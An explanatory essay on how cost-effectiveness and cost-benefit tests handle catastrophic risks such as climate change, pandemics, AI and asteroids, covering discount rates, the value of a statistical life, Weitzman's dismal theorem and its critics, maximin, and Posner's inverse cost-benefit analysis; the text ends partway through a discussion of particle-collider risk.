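# Cost-effectiveness tests and protection against catastrophic technological risk

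## What a cost-effectiveness test measures

A cost-effectiveness test is any rule under which a government or a company pays for protection only if the protection justifies its cost. Health services apply such rules to medicines, transport departments to road safety, and environmental regulators to pollution limits. In the United States, presidents have required or encouraged the practice since the early 1980s, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the Environmental Protection Agency. Federal agencies must formally analyze the costs and benefits of any regulation that they expect to affect the economy by $100 million or more. But only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for such an analysis, and parts of the Clean Air Act forbid it.

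Critics argue that cost-effectiveness tests lead societies to buy too little protection against slow or improbable catastrophes, chiefly climate change, pandemics and AI. A safeguard has to be paid for today, from a budget that somebody has to defend, while the disaster it prevents may be decades away and would mostly affect other countries. Critics conclude that officials who weigh the cost against the benefit will keep refusing worthwhile protection.

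Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which test the official is using, and people who argue about this often have different tests in mind. A hypothetical case helps distinguish these tests. Suppose a safeguard costs $100bn, all paid up front, and for the next 50 years removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20tn. Half of the $20tn represents a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, and the other half is economic damage.

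### Four tests that share a name

One way to judge the safeguard is by its cost per life saved. A 0.1% annual chance of a million deaths averages 1,000 deaths a year, or 50,000 over the 50 years, so the safeguard saves lives at $2 million each. The buyer pays if that figure is below a chosen threshold. NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service in England, works roughly this way, but its unit is the quality-adjusted life year, equal to one year of life in full health. Its standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per year gained, and its threshold for ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000. The government chose the new standard range, the first change to the core threshold in NICE's 26 years. Such a threshold is a decision about how much to spend on health, and nobody could discover it by measurement. Cost per life saved also leaves out the $10tn of economic damage.

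A second test identifies the cheapest way to reach a given goal. If a government has already resolved to remove the 0.1% chance, and another design would do so for $80bn, the $100bn safeguard fails, however large its benefits. If the only alternative costs $120bn, the safeguard passes. The test does not assess whether the goal is worth pursuing. US budget officials use "cost-effectiveness analysis" in this narrow sense and distinguish it from weighing costs against benefits. In March 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued discount rates for cost-effectiveness analysis and stated that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

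In a cost-benefit analysis, which is more ambitious, the analyst adds up all the costs and benefits of a measure in money and approves it if the benefits are larger. The EPA page explains that when the total gain exceeds the total cost, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Nobody has to pay that compensation, though, and the total doesn't show who gains. A full test is a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out nothing important. It counts every affected life, in every country, over the whole period of benefit, and it includes events that have never happened, weighted by their probability. For the safeguard, that means $20bn of expected benefit a year for 50 years. Many official analyses are narrower, and much of the disagreement over catastrophes is about the parts they leave out.

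The near-term test compares today's cost with the benefits expected within a few years or one budget period. Over four years the safeguard yields $80bn, less than its price, so it fails. The cost per life is also high, at $25 million for each of the 4,000 expected deaths prevented. None of the official methods above works this way. The near-term test is better understood as a description of what happens when a minister or a board must show results before the next election or annual report. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction, comes close to describing it. When a government prevents a catastrophe, nothing dramatic happens, and that success is hard to show to voters, so political systems lean towards immediate and more probable threats. The test's result depends heavily on the cut-off. Over seven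 years instead of four, the safeguard would have passed, even with a steep discount on the later years.

### The quantities inside the test

The $20bn a year is an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The lecture's figure for the yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300. If a fire would destroy a $600,000 house, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and an insurer with 300,000 such houses will see about a thousand burn each year and can set its premiums accordingly. The expected loss for the safeguard is calculated the same way, but nobody ever observes the average. There is roughly a 5% chance that the disaster would have struck over 50 years, and in the other 95% of cases the $100bn appears to have bought nothing.

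To include deaths in the sum, analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. In the EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL measures how a large group trades money against small risks, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At $14.2 million, the invented disaster would cost $24.2tn instead of $20tn.

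An analyst can also decline to value the deaths. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the money value of lives saved when it sets clean air rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier valuations were too uncertain. The same choice would halve the safeguard's calculated benefit to $10bn a year. Uncertainty about a value is a poor reason to enter zero, because zero is also an estimate and in this case almost certainly a worse one.

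The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example at 7% in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. An ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts a year later, $175 million after two years and $163 million after three. Because the reduction compounds, the $20bn that the safeguard yields in its fiftieth year counts as about $0.7bn at 7%, but as $7.4bn at 2%. The discounted total over all 50 years is about $276bn at 7% and $628bn at 2%.

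Economists have argued for decades over the right discount rate, and official rates have changed considerably. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts the American case. OMB lowered its default from 10% to 7% in 1992 and kept that rate in its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, which allowed lower rates in some cases. A 2023 revision lowered the default to 2%, but the government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text. Britain uses 3.5%. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thought a rate of around 3% was more defensible than 2%. The choice among these rates doesn't change the result for the invented safeguard, because its benefits begin at once and comfortably exceed its cost at every one of them.

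National borders do change the result. Protection from a worldwide disaster is a global public good, which means it benefits every country whether or not that country has paid. If a country that would bear 15% of the $20tn loss buys the safeguard alone and counts only its own benefit, it pays $100bn and gets about $41bn at a 7% discount rate, or $94bn at 2%. It should therefore refuse, and so should every other country with a share that size or smaller. But if all countries split the bill in proportion to what they stand to lose, the same country pays $15bn for a benefit of $41bn at the 7% rate, and the purchase is easy to justify. The lecture describes the resulting temptation for each government to hope that the others will pay.

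The 2003 American guidance, now back in force, directs analysts to concentrate on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision allowed more scope for counting effects abroad. For the country with the 15% share, the result also depends on a small difference in the discount rate. OMB's draft of the 2023 revision proposed 1.7%, which it later rounded up to 2%. At 1.7%, that country's benefit is $100.5bn and the safeguard narrowly passes. Cordes objected at the time that a figure like 1.7% gave a false impression of precision, which is hard to dispute when rounding alone can decide a purchase of this size.

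If an analyst counts only losses already on record, protection against a disaster that has never happened will appear to have no benefit and will fail the test.

| Benefits counted | Value | Against a cost of $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, first four years, no discounting | $80bn | Fails |
| Worldwide, 50 years at 7% | about $276bn | Passes |
| Worldwide, 50 years at 2% | about $628bn | Passes |
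| One country's 15% share, 50 years at 7% | about $41bn | Fails |
| One country's 15% share, 50 years at 2% | about $94bn | Fails |
| Only losses already on record | nothing | Fails |

### Slow, recurring and unprecedented catastrophes

These restrictions affect some dangers more than others. Climate change unfolds slowly, and spending to limit it comes decades before most of the benefit, so the discount rate matters far more than it did above. Suppose the safeguard's benefits of $20bn a year began only after 50 years and then lasted for another 50. At a 2% discount rate, they are worth about $233bn today and the safeguard still passes. At 7% they are worth about $9bn, and no plausible change to the other inputs would make it pass. National borders also matter, because a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone.

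Pandemics recur, so analysts can estimate their frequency from past outbreaks, and even those who insist on recorded losses will find plenty. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings before COVID-19, according to the Australian Treasury lecture. The near-term test is a greater threat to pandemic preparation than the demand for recorded losses. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, a government with a four-year term has about a 92% chance of leaving office before one starts, so its preparations will probably look like waste to the people who paid for them.

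A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be unprecedented. If an analyst requires a historical record, lengthening the horizon or lowering the discount rate doesn't help, because there is no recorded loss to multiply. The result therefore depends on an assumed probability, and some economists doubt that anyone can responsibly assign one (a situation they call deep uncertainty). Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem. Cordes recommends it for effects that are hard to value, but it also suits uncertain probabilities. Instead of defending a figure of 0.1%, the analyst calculates the probability at which the safeguard's expected benefits would equal its cost. In the invented case, this is about 1 in 2,800 a year at a 7% discount rate and 1 in 6,300 at 2%. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below those figures.

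Some dangers have only a partial historical record. Disease has a long history, but there is no record of an engineered pandemic on a catastrophic scale. The lecture cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. At $10 million a life, an analyst who went by recorded deaths alone would value the prevention of bioterrorism at $90 million for the whole half-century, a figure that few people who work on the problem would accept.

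### Under-investment compared with what?

A society under-invests in protection if it spends less than some benchmark level, so the claim means little until someone names the benchmark. Two critics who use different benchmarks could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether it had spent too little. Suppose the country with the 15% share refuses to buy the safeguard. That is under-investment under a full test of worldwide benefits, but the refusal is correct under a cost-benefit analysis of the country's own interests at 7%, because buying would have wasted $59bn.

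The benchmark in the lecture is the benefit to society as a whole. An extra dollar of protection is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it, so people who follow their own interests will stop paying too soon. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much more they should spend.

Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that if policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. This figure counts only what people now alive would pay for their own safety, with nothing added for future generations. Jones notes that it also depends on how effective the spending is, so a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth roughly a tenth of the sum.

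Adding up the benchmarks for single dangers can also overstate how much a society should invest in protection. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) summarises work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who point out that the conventional method suits projects too small to shift the whole economy, whereas averting a catastrophe would shift it. Once a society has removed one great danger, it has less reason to pay to remove the next. In their numerical example, each of seven catastrophes is worth averting on its own, but only five are worth averting together. Someone who summed the seven separate benchmarks would wrongly conclude that a society averting only those five was under-investing.

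Finding a gap between spending and a benchmark also does not show what caused it. Jones finds a large gap using the ordinary VSL, the tool that critics blame. The lecture attributes the gap to future people having no vote, countries waiting for others to pay, markets rewarding new capabilities more than safeguards, limited evidence, and short political attention spans. It hardly mentions cost-effectiveness tests among these causes.

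There are four competing views about what, if anything, has gone wrong. The first is that the test itself fails, because multiplying probability by loss gives no usable answer when losses are extreme and probabilities are unknown. The second is that the arithmetic works but governments do too little of it, and that a full test would require far more protection than they now buy. The third, held by sceptics, is that societies also overspend on some feared dangers while neglecting others, so dropping the test could make matters worse. The fourth is that political incentives matter more than any test, since officials who gain nothing from prevention will neglect it whatever analysts conclude. The disagreement is partly about method, including whether anyone can put a defensible probability on an unprecedented event and how much weight distant years and foreign lives should carry. It is also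 about evidence, including whether spending falls short of a stated benchmark for all dangers or only some, and whether governments that changed their test would then buy anything different.

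## The view that the test fails for extreme losses

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, the value today of insurance against a ruinous future has no upper limit. He called this the "dismal theorem." It challenges cost-benefit analysis more deeply than the complaints about short horizons and national borders do, because an analyst could count every life in every country and still get an answer that depended mostly on a guess about the worst case.

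### Thin tails and fat tails

The theorem concerns the tail of a probability distribution, where the worst outcomes lie. As outcomes grow worse, they become rarer very quickly in a thin tail but only slowly in a fat one. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrated the difference with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He adjusted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve so that both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

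| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

An analyst can't use evidence about moderate warming to determine which curve is right, because the two curves match in that range. At 10°C, however, the fat-tailed curve gives a probability 20,000 times that of the thin-tailed curve.

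How much a fat tail adds to the expected loss depends on how fast damage grows with warming. On the fat-tailed curve, each doubling of warming, from 3°C to 6°C and from 6°C to 12°C, divides the probability by about eight. If damage rises fourfold with each doubling, each doubling adds less to the expected loss than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. If damage rises tenfold, each doubling adds more, and the total grows without limit. On the thin-tailed curve, going from 6°C to 12°C divides the probability by about 70 million, which no plausible growth in damage could offset.

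Weitzman drew on the 2007 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. In its 2021 assessment, the panel judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, so a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more now looks rather high. But Weitzman's argument depends on how quickly the probabilities fall beyond 5°C, which the newer range doesn't determine.

### How the dismal theorem works

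Weitzman compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, an uncertain quantity C that remains after all climate damage. He asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption at the later date. The answer depends on how poor the recipients might be, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. Its value is 1/C^η, where η, which economists call relative risk aversion, determines how fast the value rises as consumption falls. At η = 2, a common choice, the unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it. As C approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

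The calculation also depends on the probability of such poverty. Weitzman starts with a bell curve for the growth of consumption, measured as the logarithm of C. If analysts knew how wide the curve was, extreme poverty would be so improbable that the calculation would give a finite answer. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, few or none of which come from a catastrophe. So they must average over bell curves of different widths, and the wide ones account for nearly all the probability of extreme poverty.

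The same thing happens on a small scale when two experts disagree. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), a workshop draft, puts numbers on Weitzman's example of a homeowner with two advisers. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner gives the first a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. The weighted average is about 1 in 2,200, more than four times the favoured estimate. A policy that costs $200 and pays $500,000 after a fire then has an expected payout of about $230, so the homeowner should buy it even while believing that the adviser who calls it a waste is probably right.

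In Weitzman's model, averaging over every possible width turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. If the tail falls as the tenth power of the distance from the centre, an outcome with a logarithm of −40 is about 1,000 times less probable than one with a logarithm of −20. At η = 2, however, an extra unit is e^40 times as valuable in the worse outcome, or more than 200 quadrillion times. The product of probability and value keeps growing further along the tail, so the expected value of the guaranteed unit is infinite. With more observations the tail would fall faster, perhaps as the hundredth power, but exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of evidence.

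The infinity comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. When the logarithm of C is −20, for example, people consume about two billionths of what they consume today. Weitzman knew this and put a floor under consumption, at the point where the loss amounts to death or the end of civilisation. He tied the floor to something like the value of a statistical life, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. With η at 2, a multiple of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a multiple of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. The answer is then finite for any given multiple, but it grows without limit as the multiple grows.

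Nobody knows what the multiple should be when civilisation is at stake. In one of Weitzman's examples, the multiple is 1,000 and a catastrophe that would end all life has a 0.5% chance. People should then be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if the multiple is 100, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, and 98% if it is 10,000. The recommended sacrifice therefore ranges from a third of consumption to nearly all of it, depending on an input that no study could measure.

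### Nordhaus's and Tol's objections

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the best-known economic model of climate change, accepted the mathematics but thought the assumptions too special. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that many uncertain situations don't meet them, and he examined two of the assumptions more closely in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

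One of Weitzman's assumptions is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and $10tn would deflect it. On this assumption, the world should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it were 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive. The same reasoning would also apply to each of the many other unlikely ways the world could end. Nordhaus, quoted by Rendall, warned that people who accepted it would "likely drown in a sea of anxiety".

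The tail must also be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. Nordhaus used a simpler version in which consumption itself, instead of its logarithm, follows a power law with exponent k. The expected value of an extra unit is then finite as long as η is less than k + 1. To estimate k, he examined declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, and wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst declines. He estimated the exponent at about 4.2 for large declines generally and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, η would have to reach about 3.4 to produce the dismal result, but Weitzman's examples use 2.

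This is good evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about a global one, because people in a collapsing country can trade with their neighbours, accept aid and leave, whereas the world has no neighbours. None of the 188 countries had gone through anything like 10°C of warming. Switching from the logarithm of consumption to consumption itself also helps Nordhaus's case a good deal, because a power law in consumption is only an exponential decline in its logarithm, which Weitzman would count as a thin tail.

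Another objection is that the theorem does not account for policy. In *Author Reply to Reader Comment*, Tol (2010) called it incomplete because it leaves out the cost of cutting emissions. A huge expected loss justifies spending only if the spending would reduce it. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence. Tol still thought the result important, and had published a small version of it in 2003. He concluded that economists should interpret estimates of climate damage very carefully.

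Weitzman had already replied to the first round of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount to prevent a climate catastrophe. An analyst can easily get rid of the infinity by capping the loss, cutting off the tail or choosing a gentler formula for the value of consumption. But each repair gives a different finite number, the differences can be enormous, and evidence can't settle which is right. Weitzman's conclusion was more modest than the theorem's name suggests, and much easier to defend. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to publish results under many different assumptions about extremes and admit it when the results disagreed.

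### Which objections hold

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found most of the criticisms unconvincing. Some economists had argued that the infinity applies only to the first small unit that people set aside for the future. Once they have set aside a guaranteed amount, consumption can't fall to zero, and the value of adding more is finite. Millner replied that nobody can guarantee such an amount, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that disaster remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore modelled emission cuts that change the odds without guaranteeing the outcome. He used a fat tail from a published model of climate feedbacks and assumed that damage rises with the square of the warming. If no affordable policy thins that tail, welfare has no finite value once risk aversion, η, exceeds 1.5, which is quite moderate.

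Other critics pointed out that physics limits the warming possible by any given date, because the hottest outcomes take the longest to arrive. Millner thought this might well be true. But limiting warming doesn't limit the loss, because consumption would reach zero at some finite temperature. Many models use damage formulas that rule this out, so consumption in them stays above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

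The objection about the value of consumption near zero did hold. Using a formula that keeps this value finite, Millner got finite answers even with fat tails, and the tail made little difference over a plausible range of settings. So the theorem depends on how bad a society considers its own ruin, which is partly an ethical question. Surveys of what people would pay may not answer it. Millner showed that even if no individual regards ruin as infinitely bad, a standard method of combining their preferences can still produce an infinite value, because the few most risk-averse people dominate the total.

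In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three climate-economy models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, 100,000 times each with varying inputs. They measured how fast the tail fell in the distribution of estimated damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, using an index that is below 1 when the tail is so fat that no average exists. On the estimators that worked reliably, the index stayed above 2 for DICE and PAGE, which means a thin tail. For FUND, it fell below 1 in some runs that weighted losses to poor regions more heavily. With this weighting and η at 1, one standard estimate of FUND's index was 0.54 when the model discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year, 0.62 at 1% and 3.5 at 3%.

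These results don't fully support either side. PAGE's thin tail partly reflects the modellers' decision to set fixed upper and lower limits on its uncertain inputs, the sort of cut-off Weitzman objected to. But he had also suggested that the debate over discount rates might matter less than the debate over catastrophe, and in FUND a higher discount rate removes the problem. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and couldn't reject the theorem. The journal version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), describes this as qualified support.

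### Choosing without probabilities

Weitzman kept probabilities in the calculation, however rough they were. Some economists and philosophers think this is a mistake under deep uncertainty. Others hold that a rational person can always form a subjective probability and should act on it. The simplest alternative that doesn't use probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

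Suppose a government applies maximin to the hypothetical safeguard from the previous section, which costs $100bn and removes the chance of a $20tn disaster. The worst outcome is a loss of $20tn without the safeguard and $100bn with it, so the government buys it, and nobody has to defend 0.1% or any other estimate of the disaster's probability. But under the same rule, the government would also buy the safeguard at $19tn, even if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was one in a billion.

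Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed OIRA under President Obama, considers maximin a bad rule for regulation in general, for reasons of this kind. In *Maximin* (2020), he defends it only when regulators cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is truly catastrophic. Even then, the case for the rule weakens if removing the danger would cost a great deal or sacrifice very large gains. Sunstein has in mind new technologies that might bring what he calls miracles. These are the opposite of worst cases, and a maximin regulator would ignore them.

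However, the condition about cost brings back a good deal of cost-benefit analysis. Almost everyone would pay $1bn to remove the risk of a $20tn disaster, and hardly anyone would pay $19tn. Between those prices, an official has to decide how much is too much, which seems hard to do without some idea of how likely the disaster is.

Precautions have worst cases too. The philosopher Neil Manson, whose example Rendall discusses, imagines that deep cuts in emissions cause a worldwide depression, which brings to power militarist governments that fight a nuclear war. Weitzman raised a similar worry about the fat tails of nuclear power, deliberate cooling of the climate and storing carbon in the ocean floor. If the worst outcome is human extinction whether or not a government acts, maximin gives the government no reason to prefer either option. Rendall replies that scientists understand how greenhouse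 gases could cause a catastrophe, whereas the route from emission cuts to nuclear war is mere speculation. This reply is sensible, but it depends on comparing likelihoods, which people who adopt maximin say they cannot do.

One compromise between maximin and a single best guess is to take a range of credible probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable one. Unlike maximin, this rule doesn't commit a government to paying any price to prevent a far-fetched disaster. For the invented safeguard, the break-even chance was about 1 in 2,800 a year at a 7% discount rate. If credible estimates ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, a government following the rule would buy the safeguard, and a government relying on the lowest estimate would not. Somebody still has to decide which estimates are credible, and for AI that is a large part of the dispute.

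### Losses that nobody can undo

Irreversibility gives a separate reason for caution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pollutant will cause $5tn of damage, that preventing it now would cost $100bn, and that scientists will know within ten years whether it is harmful. If a clean-up at that point would cost $200bn, waiting has an expected cost of $20bn, and the government should wait. If nobody can clean it up, waiting has an expected cost of $500bn, so the government should act now, even though the probability and size of the damage are the same.

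Nordhaus had argued that governments could watch the climate and change policy if it proved very sensitive. Weitzman thought this relied more on faith than on evidence. By his rough figures, about 70% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years. Oceans also absorb heat slowly, so much of the warming arrives long after the emissions that caused it. By the time the signs of disaster were clear, it might be too late to do much about it.

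Irreversibility doesn't always favour protection, however. Weitzman himself noted that massive investment in low-carbon technology is also hard to undo, and that some of it may turn out to be unnecessary. An analyst can account for both irreversible harm and irreversible investment by modelling what people will learn later and what they will still be able to change. An analysis that ignores irreversibility is a poor one, but that is no reason to think a better one would fail. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversibility, since nobody would be left to correct anything.

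An analyst also has to consider the worst scenarios in the first place. In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected catastrophic climate outcomes, and call for work on how warming might cause mass deaths, wars and financial crises. They also consider expected-value analysis insufficient for such risks, according to a summary in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). Nordhaus, who often disagreed with Weitzman, had conceded in 2010 that few studies of economic impact looked beyond 2.5°C of warming.

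Such neglect of extreme scenarios can make a danger look small. Weitzman complained that the standard analysis recommended letting carbon dioxide approach 700 parts per million, about two and a half times the highest level in 800,000 years, and treated this as unremarkable. A common damage formula put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of output, although its author had never meant it for such temperatures. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would still be 44 times as rich as today with that loss, compared with 55 times without it. That result is clearly implausible, even without the dismal theorem. More research on extreme scenarios would help to correct such figures, though estimates for the most extreme ones would still rest on judgement.

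### Probabilities close to zero

Analysts sometimes avoid the problem with a de minimis rule, under which they treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The rule saves officials' limited time, since without a threshold they could be asked to consider any catastrophe someone can imagine. Weitzman called such cut-offs "arbitrary and problematic", and objected to treating a small, imprecise probability as precisely zero.

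Small probabilities can still carry large expected losses. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a figure of about 1 in 100 million for the yearly chance that an asteroid or comet will cause human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 80 deaths a year, or $800m a year at $10 million a life, excluding future generations. An official analysis that ignored probabilities below one in a million would count this loss as zero.

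The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the danger. The invented disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year but about a 5% chance over 50 years. With a threshold of 1%, an analyst would ignore it in a yearly assessment and include it in a 50-year one. If the world faces 1,000 independent dangers, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, an analyst with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would ignore them all, although the chance that at least one will strike in a given year is nearly 10%.

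Without any threshold, tiny probabilities can determine every decision. The usual comparison is with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because any chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite loss. Rendall explains why infinite stakes make such reasoning useless. If a climate catastrophe were infinitely bad, burning as much coal as possible would have an infinite expected loss, but so would cutting emissions, because the cuts might conceivably lead to catastrophe, and an official couldn't rank the two. If the loss is finite, however enormous, the official can compare the probabilities of catastrophe, and burning the coal is clearly worse.

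Problems remain even if the loss is finite. Suppose somebody proposes a project that would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, and suppose that 10^16 people might live in the future if humanity survives. The project saves 10,000 lives on average, so it beats a vaccine programme that is certain to save 5,000. If the reduction were one in a quadrillion, the project would save only 10. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart, and whoever proposed the project has an incentive to choose the larger one.

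Weitzman also listed several other dangers that might be as bad as extreme climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He ranked climate change first, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. A society can't give up 83% of its consumption for each danger, so it has to compare their probabilities and the costs of protection to decide which deserves the most.

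### Careless use or failure in principle

Nordhaus describes a check that helps tell a bad analysis from a method that can't work. In his example, a planner has to decide how close to an earthquake fault people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and arrives at a distance of 100 metres. The planner then repeats the analysis with thresholds of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, ignoring the rarest earthquakes did no harm. If it rises and then levels off, ignoring them was a mistake, and including them has corrected it. But if the distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never levels off, there is no best distance.

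To show that cost-benefit analysis fails in principle for some catastrophe, a critic would have to find that last pattern in the recommended policy. Finding it only in the estimated loss wouldn't be enough, because of the objection Tol and Nordhaus raised about missing policies. The pattern would also have to persist when the analyst puts a finite value on ruin and includes the dangers of the precaution. The results from FUND come closest, but they concern the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, not the choice of a policy, and they depend on a low discount rate.

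Critics could also argue from deep uncertainty without invoking infinite values. They would need to show that credible probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point and that no feasible research would narrow the range. They would also need a rule that leads to better choices without implicitly relying on those same probabilities. Maximin doesn't clearly meet this requirement once its defenders add the conditions that make it reasonable.

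## The view that a full test demands far more protection

Other critics of current policy think cost-benefit analysis works well enough but complain that governments rarely apply it to catastrophes. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, argued this in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He considered asteroid impacts, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and a hypothetical accident in a particle collider, and concluded that the United States was doing too little about each. He blamed this partly on "imagination cost". He told an audience in 2005 that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously", according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

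### Posner's inverse test

Posner used what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis", a rough form of break-even analysis. He divided the yearly budget for preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which the budget would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is clearly much higher, the government should spend more, though Posner did not try to calculate exactly how much.

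In *The Big One*, a critical review of the book, Parson (2007) works through the figures for bioterrorism. Posner imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, that is a loss of $700tn, which he raised to $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars) to allow for other harm. The government was spending about $2bn a year on prevention, which made sense only if the yearly chance of such an attack was about 2 in a million. Parson guessed that the chance was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which is 50 to 5,000 times higher.

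The asteroid case depends less on guesswork, because astronomers can track the objects and study the craters left by earlier ones. An asteroid two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, and the yearly chance of one hitting the Earth is about 1 in 250,000. At $2 million a life, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, compared with the roughly $4 million the United States was spending.

The method doesn't always support spending more. For abrupt climate change, Posner counted only part of the American budget and assumed that the loss would begin at once. After Parson corrected both, the budget implied a yearly probability of abrupt climate change of about 1 in 10,000, which was within the range of expert estimates, so spending might have been about right.

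One of Posner's assumptions is very hard to defend. For probabilities below one in a million, he cut the value of a life a hundredfold, to $50,000, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. By his figures, an asteroid that killed all 6 billion people then alive would cost $600tn, even though he doubled the number of deaths to allow for future people. That is a fifth of the loss he assigned to the smaller asteroid, which would kill a quarter of humanity.

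The inverse test also leaves out what the money would achieve. Tol and Nordhaus made a similar complaint about the dismal theorem. Parson gives a formula that accounts for the effect of spending. If each 1% increase in spending reduces the probability by 1%, the best budget equals the remaining expected loss, as Posner assumed. If it reduces the probability by only 0.1%, the best budget is a tenth of that loss. Posner (2006) took more account of this effect in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. He thought warning sirens and better emergency services would have been worth their cost before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but moving people away from the coast would not have been, except in the most exposed or least valuable areas.

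### The risk from a particle collider

The collider is the most striking of Posner's examples and the least well supported. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei at very high energies, and some people feared that this would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nearby nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and it might keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

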